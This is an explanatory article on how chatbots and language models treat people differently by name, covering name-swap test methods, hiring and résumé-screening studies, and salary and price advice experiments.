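# Name-Based Differential Treatment by Chatbots

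## What a name tells a chatbot, and how the difference is measured

Name-based differential treatment is a difference in how a chatbot answers when nothing in the request changes except a person's name. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They base these predictions on the conversation so far, including any names in it, and names can suggest gender and race. Most American readers, for example, would guess that Emily is a woman and that Lakisha is a Black woman. Changing the name can therefore change the tone or substance of the answer, including any figure the user asked for.

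A name in a chatbot conversation can belong to the user or to someone the user mentions. Suppose a user called Lakisha asks a chatbot to improve her cover letter. If the chatbot serves her worse, she sends out a worse letter. Now suppose another user asks how much to offer Jamal Washington for a used bicycle. Jamal Washington is not in the conversation, so he may get a low offer and never learn that a chatbot had a part in it. Researchers tested the bicycle case on ChatGPT, and it suggested a lower price when the seller was called Jamal Washington than when he was called Logan Becker, according to Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), an interview with the law professor Julian Nyarko.

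Lakisha's name is a *user name*, the name of the person talking to the chatbot (not a login handle). Jamal Washington's is a *subject name*, the name of someone the request is about. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, similarly distinguishes *first-person fairness*, fair treatment of the user, from *third-person fairness*, fair treatment of people whom a model judges or describes.

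Most earlier research concerned third parties, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. Eloundou and colleagues argue that this misses the main uses of chatbots, which are closer to writing one's own résumé than to screening other people's. To check, they mixed 18,900 prompts from a public set of decision-making tests with as many real chat prompts and had an algorithm sort them into two groups by similarity of content. The groups matched the two sources almost perfectly (99.7%). The test didn't measure which kind of request produces more bias, but its result is a good reason not to assume that findings about one kind apply to the other. A single request can also raise questions of bias toward both the user and a third party. In their example, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, so Lakisha's is the user name and Emily's is the subject name.

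### How a name gets into the conversation

A subject name nearly always reaches the chatbot because the user typed or pasted it. A user's own name can reach it in more ways. The user may sign a message or paste a résumé with her name at the top, though only the rest of the request shows whether the résumé is hers or a candidate's. The chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name. ChatGPT has *custom instructions*, a free-text profile included with every chat, and *memory*, which carries details from one chat into later ones. According to Eloundou and colleagues, in 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of a user's chats, and the name was the most common single memory. They ran the same kind of test through custom instructions and through memory, and the gender differences followed almost the same pattern (a correlation of 0.97).

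That 15% is probably out of date, because ChatGPT's memory has expanded a great deal since. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, the first version, in April 2024, saved facts during a chat and mostly needed a strong hint, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws memories out of past chats without being told to, and in 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process. As of autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT may also use the account name when it is relevant, provided the user lets it refer to chat history. It may therefore have a user's name even if she has never typed it into a chat.

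The other large chatbots have moved the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat, though by default it leaves out personal or sensitive ones. Users can also move stored names between companies. Anthropic gives people switching to Claude a prompt that has their old chatbot list everything in its memory, including the user's name. In January, Woodward's (2026) *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* announced a feature that lets Google's Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user chooses to connect them. The feature is on in each new chat unless the user turns it off for that chat.

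ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that context is likely to improve the response, so it may not use a stored name when answering a question about spreadsheet formulas.

### The name-swap test

A *name-swap test* checks whether a name matters by repeating the same request with only the name changed and comparing the answers. Social scientists ran such tests on people long before chatbots existed. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. For a typical advertisement, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair would carry a distinctively Black name and which a distinctively white one.

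Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks. The economists estimated that a white name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of work experience. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, the gap has to come from the names. Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors in each pair differed in ways besides race, and they knew the study's purpose.

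About 88% of employers in the experiment treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling neither. The average gap came from the rest, with 8.4% of all employers favouring the white names and 3.5% favouring the Black ones.

Chatbots are easier to test than employers. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but researchers can send a model the same request thousands of times. As Nyarko points out in the Stanford HAI interview, companies keep the inner workings of most popular models closed, so outsiders can do little but compare inputs and outputs. Researchers usually replay only the first message of a chat, because if the first answer changes with the name, a real user might have replied differently, and the rest of the stored conversation no longer fits.

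The quantity that a name-swap test estimates, for a request *x* and two groups of names A and B, is

**D(x) = mean of Y(x, n) over names n in A − mean of Y(x, n) over names n in B**

where *Y(x, n)* is the outcome when request *x* comes with name *n*. It has to be a number. For a pay question it is an amount in dollars. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 or 0, and the mean is then the share of yeses. Letters and stories have no natural number, so human raters or a *judge model* (a language model that rates or compares other models' answers) must first turn them into one. Studies then average D(x) over many requests. That average can hide things, since a gap in favour of A on one request cancels a gap in favour of B on another. It also matters whether a study reports the difference or the ratio. The callback gap sounds modest as 3.2 points and large as 50%, and both are correct.

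### Why one pair of names is not enough

Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, even when the user's name stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a request about "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. If it chose each reading half the time regardless of the user's name, then comparing one answer to a woman with one answer to a man would show education for her and engineering for him a quarter of the time, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse would happen just as often. A screenshot of two answers is therefore very weak evidence, and only repeated samples can show whether the name changes the odds.

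Detecting a small difference takes many samples. For a question that a model answers "yes" half the time, with 100 independent answers per group, chance alone typically moves the difference between groups by about 7 percentage points, which is enough to hide a real gap of 5. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes roughly 20,000 answers per group. The wording of the request also adds noise. In the ECE example, replacing "5" with "some" eliminated the difference between the two names. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, allowed for both problems by taking three answers to every prompt and placing each name in five differently worded phrases.

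Callback rates also vary between names within the same group. In the 2004 experiment, Emily got callbacks 7.9% of the time and Ebony 9.6%. Someone testing only those two names would have concluded that employers preferred Black applicants. Rates for the Black women's names ran from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, and rates for the white men's names ran from 5.9% for Todd to 15.9% for Brad. Much of this variation may be luck, since each woman's name went out on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. For every group except Black women, Bertrand and Mullainathan could not rule out that all the names in the group did equally well. Averaging over many names keeps a single unusual or lucky name from deciding the result.

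### Where the names come from

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, selecting those far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black by frequency.

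Studies of chatbots lean on larger American records:

| Study | Source of names | Rule for choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, gender | Social Security records of births, 1960–2023 | The 15 most common names for each gender, each over 98% female or male |
| Eloundou and colleagues, race | Lists from earlier academic studies | 40 names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders |
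| Weeber and colleagues | North Carolina voter registration | At least 90% of bearers share the trait; five names per group |

North Carolina's voter file records each voter's age, gender and race together, so Weeber and colleagues could choose names that signal race while controlling for age and gender. They also looked for names that signal a non-binary user, but the method did not work. They could only find names that do not lean clearly towards one gender, and they relabelled that group "unisex" because having such a name does not make someone non-binary.

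Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared three lists of names in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They drew the names from three sources with little overlap, keeping the 50 most distinctive for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender. They gave each name to the model as if it came from stored memory, and measured how much the answers changed compared with using no name. The pattern of changes was nearly the same for all three lists, with correlations of about 0.99. This is limited evidence that the choice of list doesn't matter, because the changes for Black names and for white names also correlated at about 0.99. Most of what the lists have in common may be the effect of having any name in memory.

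### What else a name signals

A distinctively Black name is an imperfect proxy for being Black. Many Black Americans have names that would not appear on any list of such names, and people associate the listed names with more than race.

Class is the most serious of these. In the 2004 experiment, 91.7% of Massachusetts girls with one of the white women's names had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 83.9% of white girls overall. For the Black women's names the figure was 61.0%, compared with 70.2% of Black girls overall. The experiment had paired somewhat privileged white names with somewhat disadvantaged Black ones, so employers might have been reacting to social background. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing names within each group. If class drove the callbacks, names with better-educated mothers should have done better. In all four groups they did slightly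 worse, though the differences could have been due to chance. This is a weak test because no group had more than nine names, but an address in a better neighbourhood also did not help Black-named applicants more than white-named ones, which is further evidence against the class explanation. Both results are about employers in 2001 and 2002 and may not hold for a language model.

Names also suggest a person's age. Eloundou and colleagues' list of white women's names includes Carole and Bonnie as well as Madison and Kaitlyn, so a difference between two lists could partly be a difference between generations. Names differ in how common they are, too. Each of the thirty names in their gender comparison belongs to more than half a million people born since 1960, while their list for Black women includes Lakeisha, Lakesha, Lakeshia and Lakisha separately. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no consistent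 sign that employers favoured more common names, but rarity may affect a model because rare spellings appear less often in its training text.

A name-swap test also does not measure the effects of anything other than the name. Users from different groups write differently and ask about different things, and a chatbot may respond to those differences too. A name is one *cue*, meaning anything in the input that suggests a person's group. Other cues include dialect, past chats and direct statements such as "I am a woman".

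### Two possible sources of a difference

When a test finds a gap, the gap has two main possible causes, and both can affect the same answer.

A *learned association* is a statistical link between a name and other content that a model learned from its training data. Nyarko gives the example of used-car advertisements. If sellers with Black-sounding names tend to get less for the same car in the advertisements a model trained on, the model will tend to give a lower price when the seller in the question has such a name.

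*User tailoring* means changing an answer to suit what the model infers the user wants or needs. Nyarko imagines a financial-advice chatbot that gives more cautious investment advice to customers with Black-sounding names because, on average, they have less money to lose.

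## Hiring decisions and résumé rankings by the candidate's name

When a recruiter pastes a résumé into a chatbot, the name at the top is a subject name, so any difference in how the chatbot treats Emily and Lakisha is a matter of third-person fairness. The chatbot is answering the recruiter, so it can't be tailoring its answer to the candidate, though it may still be tailoring it to what the recruiter would like to hear.

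Researchers have repeated Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on language models many times, and the results look contradictory. Two studies from 2024 found strong preferences for white names. Later studies mostly found a slight preference for women and little or no effect of ethnicity. A large study from November 2026 found an average gender gap near zero. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked the model to do.

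| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How to compute the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by text similarity | A job description and a pile of résumés | A similarity score for each résumé | Each group's share of the top of the ranking, against its share of the pile |
| Separate rating | A job description and one résumé | A score, or a yes or no | Mean score (or share of yeses) with one group's names, minus the mean with the other's |
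| Choice | A job description and two or more candidates | One candidate | How often the model picks each group, against the rate expected from chance |

### Ranking by text similarity

Software that searches documents by meaning often relies on an embedding model, a language model that outputs a long list of numbers instead of text. Texts with similar content get similar lists. To rank résumés, the software computes one list *j* for the job description and one list *r* for each résumé, and then compares them:

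**similarity(r, j) = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)**

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The résumés with the highest scores advance. Nobody asks the model to judge the candidates. The name is part of the text, so changing it shifts *r* slightly and may move the résumé up or down the ranking.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested résumé screening with three embedding models, more than 500 real résumés and a similar number of job descriptions from nine occupations. They put 120 names on the résumés and checked which groups the software selected more often than chance would explain. It favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests. It favoured women's names in only 11.1%, and the remaining tests favoured men or showed no clear difference.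 Black men did worst. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), the models never favoured their names over those of white men.

The 85.1% figure measures how often a preference was statistically detectable. It doesn't measure the size of the preference, and with enough comparisons even a very small one is detectable. Wilson and Caliskan also found that résumé length and how often a name appears in ordinary text affected selection, so some of the racial gap may be due to differences in how common the names are.

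This result also doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves, because all three models were embedding models. Their developers started from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to retrieve documents, without the post-training that companies use to make a chatbot behave well in conversation. The finding matters for employers whose software ranks applicants by similarity, but a recruiter who asks a chatbot for its opinion is using a differently trained model for a different task.

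### Choosing from a list of names

The other large study from 2024, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024), asked chat models directly whom to hire. It sent over 750,000 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, and to Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in April 2024. It used 320 first names from voter and mortgage records, 40 for each combination of two genders and four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). At least 80% of the people with each name belonged to the group it represented.

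For the hiring test, the prompt named an occupation and listed candidates, without résumés, who were said to have similar education and experience. The model had to reply with only one name. In one version, the list held four names of the same gender, one from each racial group, and the researchers ran it 200 times per gender for each of 40 occupations. If race made no difference, the model would pick each group about 50 times in 200 runs. Another version listed eight names, one for each combination of race and gender, and was run 400 times per occupation. The researchers compared the counts with equal shares using a chi-square test, which measures whether counts differ from their expected values by more than chance alone would plausibly produce.

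Both models chose white names most often in most occupations. Among women, GPT-3.5 picked white names most often in 35 of the 40 occupations and Llama 3 did so in 29. When the list included all eight groups, white women were the most frequent choice in 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and 26 for Llama 3. White men were second, with 10 and 5. Hispanic names were not GPT-3.5's most frequent choice in any occupation, and the model disproportionately favoured Black names for one job, rapper.

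Nghiem and colleagues then compared the choices with American labour statistics for the 30 occupations they could match, of which 15 were mostly male and 15 mostly female. GPT-3.5 chose mostly women in 14 of the 15 female-dominated occupations, as a model that copied the labour market would, but it also chose mostly women in 9 of the 15 male-dominated ones. For Llama 3, the counts were 14 and 8. Both models therefore favoured women overall and also tended to match names to the gender that usually holds the job.

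The models' preference for women mostly disappeared when they were asked about pay. Each model received one candidate at a time and proposed an annual salary. Given only a name and an occupation, GPT-3.5 showed a significant gender gap in 4 of 28 occupations, and in three of those (attorney, DJ and physician) it offered women more. Llama 3 showed a gap in 12 occupations and offered women less in 11 of them. Its gaps averaged 3.75%, compared with 1.13% for GPT-3.5. Some gaps were much larger. For surgeons, Llama 3 offered white men 13.3% more than its average offer and Black women 10.2% less.

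The researchers repeated the pay test with short biographies, from which they had removed pronouns and other signs of gender. The average gaps fell to 1.17% for Llama 3 and 0.73% for GPT-3.5, though women now got less in nearly all the occupations with a significant gap. A name probably matters less once the model has other information, but part of the fall may be an artefact. The biography test collected many more answers per occupation, so smaller gaps could reach significance and pull the average down.

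*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when identical résumés were given male and female names, a model was more likely to hire the woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended a lower salary for her.

### Rating one résumé at a time

Rating each résumé separately is the closest match to the 2004 experiment, in which an employer either called an applicant or didn't. The researcher gives the model one résumé, records its score or yes-or-no answer, and repeats this with the same résumé under other names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a yes-or-no test of this kind on thirteen models, using 48,048 pairs of male and female résumés for each model. That is enough to detect a gap of one percentage point if the answers are independent.

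When models rate candidates, the gaps have mostly been small, and more of them have favoured women than men. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models score résumés and described the result as "reverse gender hiring bias". In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district to suggest applicants from different groups. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found the same tendency in hypothetical yes-or-no decisions.

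An and colleagues (2025), who summarise their work in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men but penalised Black men. If an employer interviewed everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change a candidate's chances of an interview by roughly one to three percentage points. Comparing only men with women would have missed the penalty for Black men, and pooling Black men with Black women would have understated it.

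### Choosing between two candidates

David Rozado has done the most research on how chatbots choose between two candidates. In a test first posted in 2025 and later published as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, he gave 22 models job descriptions from 70 professions. Each came with two CVs for that profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. He gave each model every pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that any difference in quality between the CVs helped each gender equally. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time overall, and all 22 chose women more often than men.

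He ran several variations to check whether the names were responsible. The preference for women grew when he added a line stating the candidate's gender, and disappeared when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between the genders. When he asked for separate ratings of the same kind of CV, women scored higher by an amount too small to matter.

The position of a CV in the prompt mattered more than the name on it. The models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. Combined with the overall rate at which they chose women, this implies that a woman won about 70% of the time when her CV came first and about 43% when it came second. If an employer always listed the men first, the model would seem to prefer men. A test that lists men and women first equally often avoids this mistake, but a model that always picked the first CV would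 then choose women exactly half the time and appear fair, even though it had ignored everything in the CVs.

Real candidates are rarely as evenly matched as those in this experiment, a limitation Rozado acknowledged. The CVs were synthetic, and he told Newsweek, in an article reposted as Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*, that the results may not carry over to candidates whose skills differ more. His next study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a January report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, partly addressed this by pairing people who differed in ways relevant to the decision as well as in gender. Twenty models judged each pair twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The scenarios also went beyond hiring.

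When being chosen was a benefit, as in promotions, university admissions and loans, most models chose women slightly more often than men. The profiles stated each person's gender along with a name, and removing the statement narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. When being chosen was a harm, as in layoffs, evictions and blame for a failed project, the models chose men and women at nearly equal rates. The preference therefore seems specific to giving someone an opportunity, which is a little surprising, because a general preference for women should also have led the models to lay off more men.

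Ethnicity mattered much less. Most models showed no significant difference between ethnic groups in favourable decisions. Pooling all the models' answers revealed an extremely small difference, which disappeared when the profiles stopped stating ethnicity and only the names indicated it. The preference for the first candidate on the list remained.

Not every test of this form favours women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, whose work The Register (2025) reported, took 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked six small open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Most of the models favoured men, particularly for better-paid jobs, but the results varied widely. Ministral 8B recommended the woman in 1.4% of cases and Gemma 2 9B in 87.3%, although both came out in 2024 and received the same advertisements. A statement about how "AI" treats women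 in hiring therefore means very little unless it names the model.

### Why a choice shows more than a rating

It may seem odd that a model can rate men and women almost equally and still choose women 57% of the time. A simple calculation shows that there need not be any contradiction. Suppose a model's rating of a candidate is the candidate's merit, plus a small bonus *b* if the name is a woman's, plus random noise with standard deviation *s*. The gap in average ratings is then just *b*. If the model compares a man and a woman of equal merit by the same process, it prefers the woman with probability

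**P(woman) = Φ(b / (s√2))**

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a distance into a probability (Φ(0) is one half). To get 56.9%, *b* only has to be about a quarter of *s*. If the model's ratings of the same résumé vary by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, the bonus is 0.07 points. Hardly anyone would worry about an average difference of 0.07 out of 10.

If the man is instead one full point better, the woman wins about 1.5% of the time with the bonus and would win about 0.9% without it, so the name now has almost no influence on the result. In this example, a small bias changes the outcome mainly in close calls, and a test with evenly matched candidates consists entirely of close calls. Models don't literally compare two ratings, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the two kinds of test can give different results for the same model.

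Employers often have to choose between similar candidates, because many applicants for an ordinary job have similar résumés. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, all equally qualified, and the employer's software picks a woman over a man 57% of the time. If it pairs each woman with a man and keeps one person from each pair, the ten people chosen will include 5.7 women on average, a modest effect.

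But suppose the employer wants a shortlist of five, and the software compares every candidate with every other and ranks them by wins. Each candidate goes through 19 comparisons. A woman can expect 9 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.57 = 10.2 wins and a man 8.8. Luck moves each total by about 2.2 wins, so many men still finish ahead of many women. Even so, if the comparisons are independent, the shortlist will have about 3.5 women and 1.5 men on average, which gives each woman about a 35% chance of being on it and each man about 15%. If the preference were 52% instead of 57%, the shortlist would have about 2.8 women and 2.2 men.

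So a chatbot that picks the woman in 57% of single comparisons produces a shortlist that is 70% women. The size of the effect depends on how the employer uses the answers, so tests of single decisions can't measure it.

### Gaps that cancel across occupations

The largest recent study complicates this further, because a model may favour women for one job and men for another. A team based at Bocconi University in Milan published the study, *Automating inequality?*, in the journal PNAS in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. Models then screened applications and recommended pay. The plan Elass preregistered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024) had three conditions, in which the prompt describes the job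 seeker as a woman, as a man, or without a gender.

The main experiment therefore used a stated identity as its cue, and the researchers tested names separately. The two cues did not always produce the same pattern. El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* notes that the gaps in recommended pay were weaker when the model had to infer gender from a name.

The study covers both writing and reading résumés, since a job seeker may use a chatbot for the first and an employer for the second. The résumés written for women had 31.1% more terms about language skills than those written for men, 10% more about an agreeable personality, 6.5% more about tasks that don't lead to promotion, and 5.1% fewer associated with ambitious positions. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could tell whether a résumé had been written for a woman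 or a man 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so hiding the names on such résumés does not fully hide the candidates' gender.

*The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) had GPT-3.5 write résumés from names alone, using 32 names. Résumés for women's names showed less experience than those for men's. Those for Asian and Hispanic names often included foreign degrees or non-native English, although the prompt mentioned neither.

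In the screening part of the Bocconi study, women and men received nearly the same average score because gaps within occupations cancelled out. Women scored lower in jobs done mostly by men and higher in jobs done mostly by women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School who commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than one in ten workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. As in the shortlist example, the effect of a small change in scores is amplified when many candidates score close to the pass mark, because it moves a larger share of them across it.

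If 1,000 women apply for such jobs, the gap means about 48 fewer get through. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a racial gap in callbacks of 3.2 percentage points. The comparison is loose, because their figure comes from real employers and the other comes from simulated screening in English, with the American labour market as a reference. Still, it suggests that a small difference in scores should be taken seriously.

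The team's account of its results has changed. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), announcing a seminar on the same project, wrote that the models "discriminate against women", most of all in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The published version reports that women are disadvantaged in some occupations and favored in others. Both accounts say the effect depends on occupation, but the published one no longer presents an overall disadvantage for women as the main finding.

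An average across many job postings can hide gaps in individual ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings, all scored by one company's software. With all postings pooled, the software passed the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline that flags a selection process when one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. But when postings were examined separately, 26% of Black applicants had applied to a position where the software failed the rule for their group. The study observed real applications without altering them, so the gaps could come from anything that differs between groups, including qualifications, and don't show the effect of a name. Still, averaging can hide gaps in a name-swap test in the same way.

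### Why the direction of bias differs between studies

Carrasco Farré thinks the cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, but it explains only part of the disagreement. The models Rozado tested favoured women across 70 professions, whereas models that merely copied the labour market would have favoured men in many of them.

It helps to separate two quantities. For an occupation in which a share *w* of workers are women, the gap in favour of women can be written roughly as

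**gap = a + b × (w − ½)**

Here *a* is a lean that applies to every job, and *b* (unrelated to the bonus *b* above) measures how far the model copies the existing division of labour. The Bocconi study found *a* close to zero and *b* positive. Rozado's results point to a positive *a*. The models Nghiem and colleagues tested had positive values of both, since they chose mostly women in nearly all of the female-dominated occupations and in just over half of the male-dominated ones. In the Indian job advertisements, *a* varied greatly from model to model. A study's main finding can therefore depend on which occupations it includes. A model with *a* at zero and a positive *b* will appear biased against women if most of the occupations are engineering jobs, and against men if most are nursing and teaching jobs.

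The age of the models explains less than one might expect. GPT-3.5 already preferred women's names, so chat models, at least, did not shift from discriminating against women to favoring them. Racial preferences may have changed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 strongly preferred white names in Nghiem and colleagues' 2024 study, while the models in Rozado's 2026 report showed no ethnic preference from names alone. But Nghiem and colleagues gave their models almost nothing except names, and Rozado gave his models full profiles, so the difference could come from the prompts as easily as from the models.

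How a company trains its model may matter more than when the model was trained. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared 29 models across 177 occupations and concluded that alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model act as its developers intend, increases the weight of these characteristics in hiring decisions. This would be consistent with the clearest preference for men's names in this literature, which comes from embedding models that had no such training.

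Adding realistic detail about the candidate to a prompt tends to shrink the effect of the name, as the biographies did in Nghiem and colleagues' pay test, but adding detail about the employer can increase it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of women and Black candidates, in models that had looked fair on simpler prompts. Selectivity may matter because, as with evenly matched CVs, a stricter cut-off makes more decisions depend on small differences. To find out how a hiring tool treats names, employers would have to test it with their own instructions, job descriptions and pass mark.

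## Salary and price advice

People ask chatbots how much salary to request and how much to offer for a used car. The salary advice may depend on the information the chatbot has about the job seeker, and the offer it suggests for the car may depend on the seller's name. Both questions call for a dollar amount, so small differences are easier to see than in most of the tasks researchers have studied.

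### Why researchers ask for a number

A yes-or-no answer shows only whether the model's judgement falls above or below a threshold. Suppose a chatbot tells men to request $140,000 for a job and women $139,200, on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000 in each group. If researchers ask for the figure, about 600 answers per group give them a good chance of detecting the gap. If they instead ask whether $150,000 is a reasonable request, and the model says yes whenever its own figure would have been at least that high, it says yes to 2.3% of the men and 1.5% of the women. The researchers then need more than 5,000 answers per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference.

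Asking a chatbot directly about its views doesn't reveal much about its biases, because it will usually reject openly biased statements. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 refused to agree that women are bad at managing people, but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop. A request for a price or salary doesn't mention any group, so it is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

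The drawback is that nobody can look up the correct answer. Geiger, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, point out that advice on an opening offer depends partly on what the job pays and partly on how aggressively to bargain. Roughly,

**opening figure = estimated value × (1 + margin)**

where the margin is positive for someone asking for pay and negative for someone buying a bicycle. Two sensible advisers could agree about the value and still recommend different margins. Researchers therefore can't say that a particular answer is too low. They can only say that it is lower for one person than for another in the same position.

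### Prices and offers for a named person

The bicycle example with Jamal Washington and Logan Becker comes from *What's in a Name* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), first posted in February 2024 and revised in January 2025. The researchers varied only the subject's name, putting 40 names into each of 42 prompt templates and collecting 100 answers for each combination, or 168,000 in total. The requests involved buying a bicycle or a car, making a job offer, and predicting how a candidate would do in an election, among other tasks. GPT-4 was the main model, and the researchers repeated the tests on others, including GPT-4o.

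Names associated with racial minorities and with women tended to get worse outcomes, and names associated with Black women got the worst. In some of the hiring studies, names associated with Black men did worst, so the most disadvantaged group seems to depend on the task or the model.

In *What's in a Name*, Salinas and colleagues describe the biases as consistent across their templates, but the sizes varied widely. Some of the clearest gaps were in purchases. Geiger and colleagues, who modelled their own study on this one, describe its suggested opening offers as "much lower" when the seller had a name more common among women or Black people. For job offers, Salinas and colleagues found small salary gaps that did not all run in the same direction. Nghiem and colleagues also found mostly small average gaps when models proposed salaries for named candidates.

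One likely reason for the contrast is that prices for "a used bicycle" vary widely, while salaries for a particular job fall within a fairly narrow range. When a request gives less information about value, the model has to guess more, and the name can have more influence on the guess.

### What happens when the prompt includes a price

The study tested this idea by writing its requests with three levels of context. The lowest level gave little more than the name and the request. The next added qualitative details, such as a bicycle's make or condition. The numerical level added a figure relevant to the decision, such as the bicycle's estimated value.

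The figure removed most of the gaps. The qualitative details did not do so reliably, and in some cases they made the gaps larger.

The equation above suggests why. As an invented example, suppose the model guesses that a bicycle is worth $200 when Logan Becker is selling it and $150 when Jamal Washington is, and that it always advises an opening offer 20% below the value. Its advice would be to offer Logan $160 and Jamal $120. If the buyer tells the model that the bicycle is worth $180, the advice becomes $144 for both sellers, because the model no longer uses the name to guess the value.

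Now suppose the name affected the margin instead, so that the model advised opening 20% below the value with Logan but 40% below with Jamal. Stating the value would not close the gap, because the offers would still be $144 and $108. But giving the model a number did close most of the gaps, which suggests that names affected its estimate of value more than the margin. It isn't proof, because a stated price might also lead the model to apply a standard margin that it would not otherwise have used.

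If a prompt gives only qualitative details, such as "good condition," the model still has to turn them into dollars, and it may do that differently for different names. Including a number in the prompt didn't always remove the gap between names. *What's in a Name* still found one in a question about a candidate for city council.

These results also suggest that the effect is smaller in everyday use than with the barest prompts. Someone answering a real advertisement usually knows the asking price and may well include it in the prompt. The risk is greater for things without an obvious price, such as a freelance job or second-hand furniture, where the user is asking because she has no figure in mind.

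### Salary advice from four versions of ChatGPT

Geiger and colleagues asked the job-offer question from both the employee's and the employer's side, varying pronouns instead of names. In the employee's version, the user was a recent graduate about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the message included a line such as "My pronouns are she/her". In the employer's version, a hiring manager asked what to offer the same graduate, and the pronoun appeared only in a sentence about the candidate's degree. Each prompt asked for only an opening figure.

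The researchers also varied the graduate's university and subject, which gave 7,600 different prompts. They sent each prompt 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT on 29 and 30 June 2024, for a total of 395,200 queries. The experiment cost about $108.

| Version | He minus she, employee asks | He minus she, employer asks | Employee's figure minus employer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | $847 | $331 | $4,321 |
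| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | $783 | −$339 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $1,324 | $132 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $809 | −$551 | $22,357 |

All the amounts are differences between averages. When the employee asked, all four versions suggested a higher salary for he/him than for she/her. The gaps were statistically significant but small, at around 1% of the salary. Each average comes from 12,350 answers, enough to detect a very slight difference. The models usually answered in steps of $5,000, so GPT-4o's gap of $809 is equivalent to about one answer in six moving by one step.

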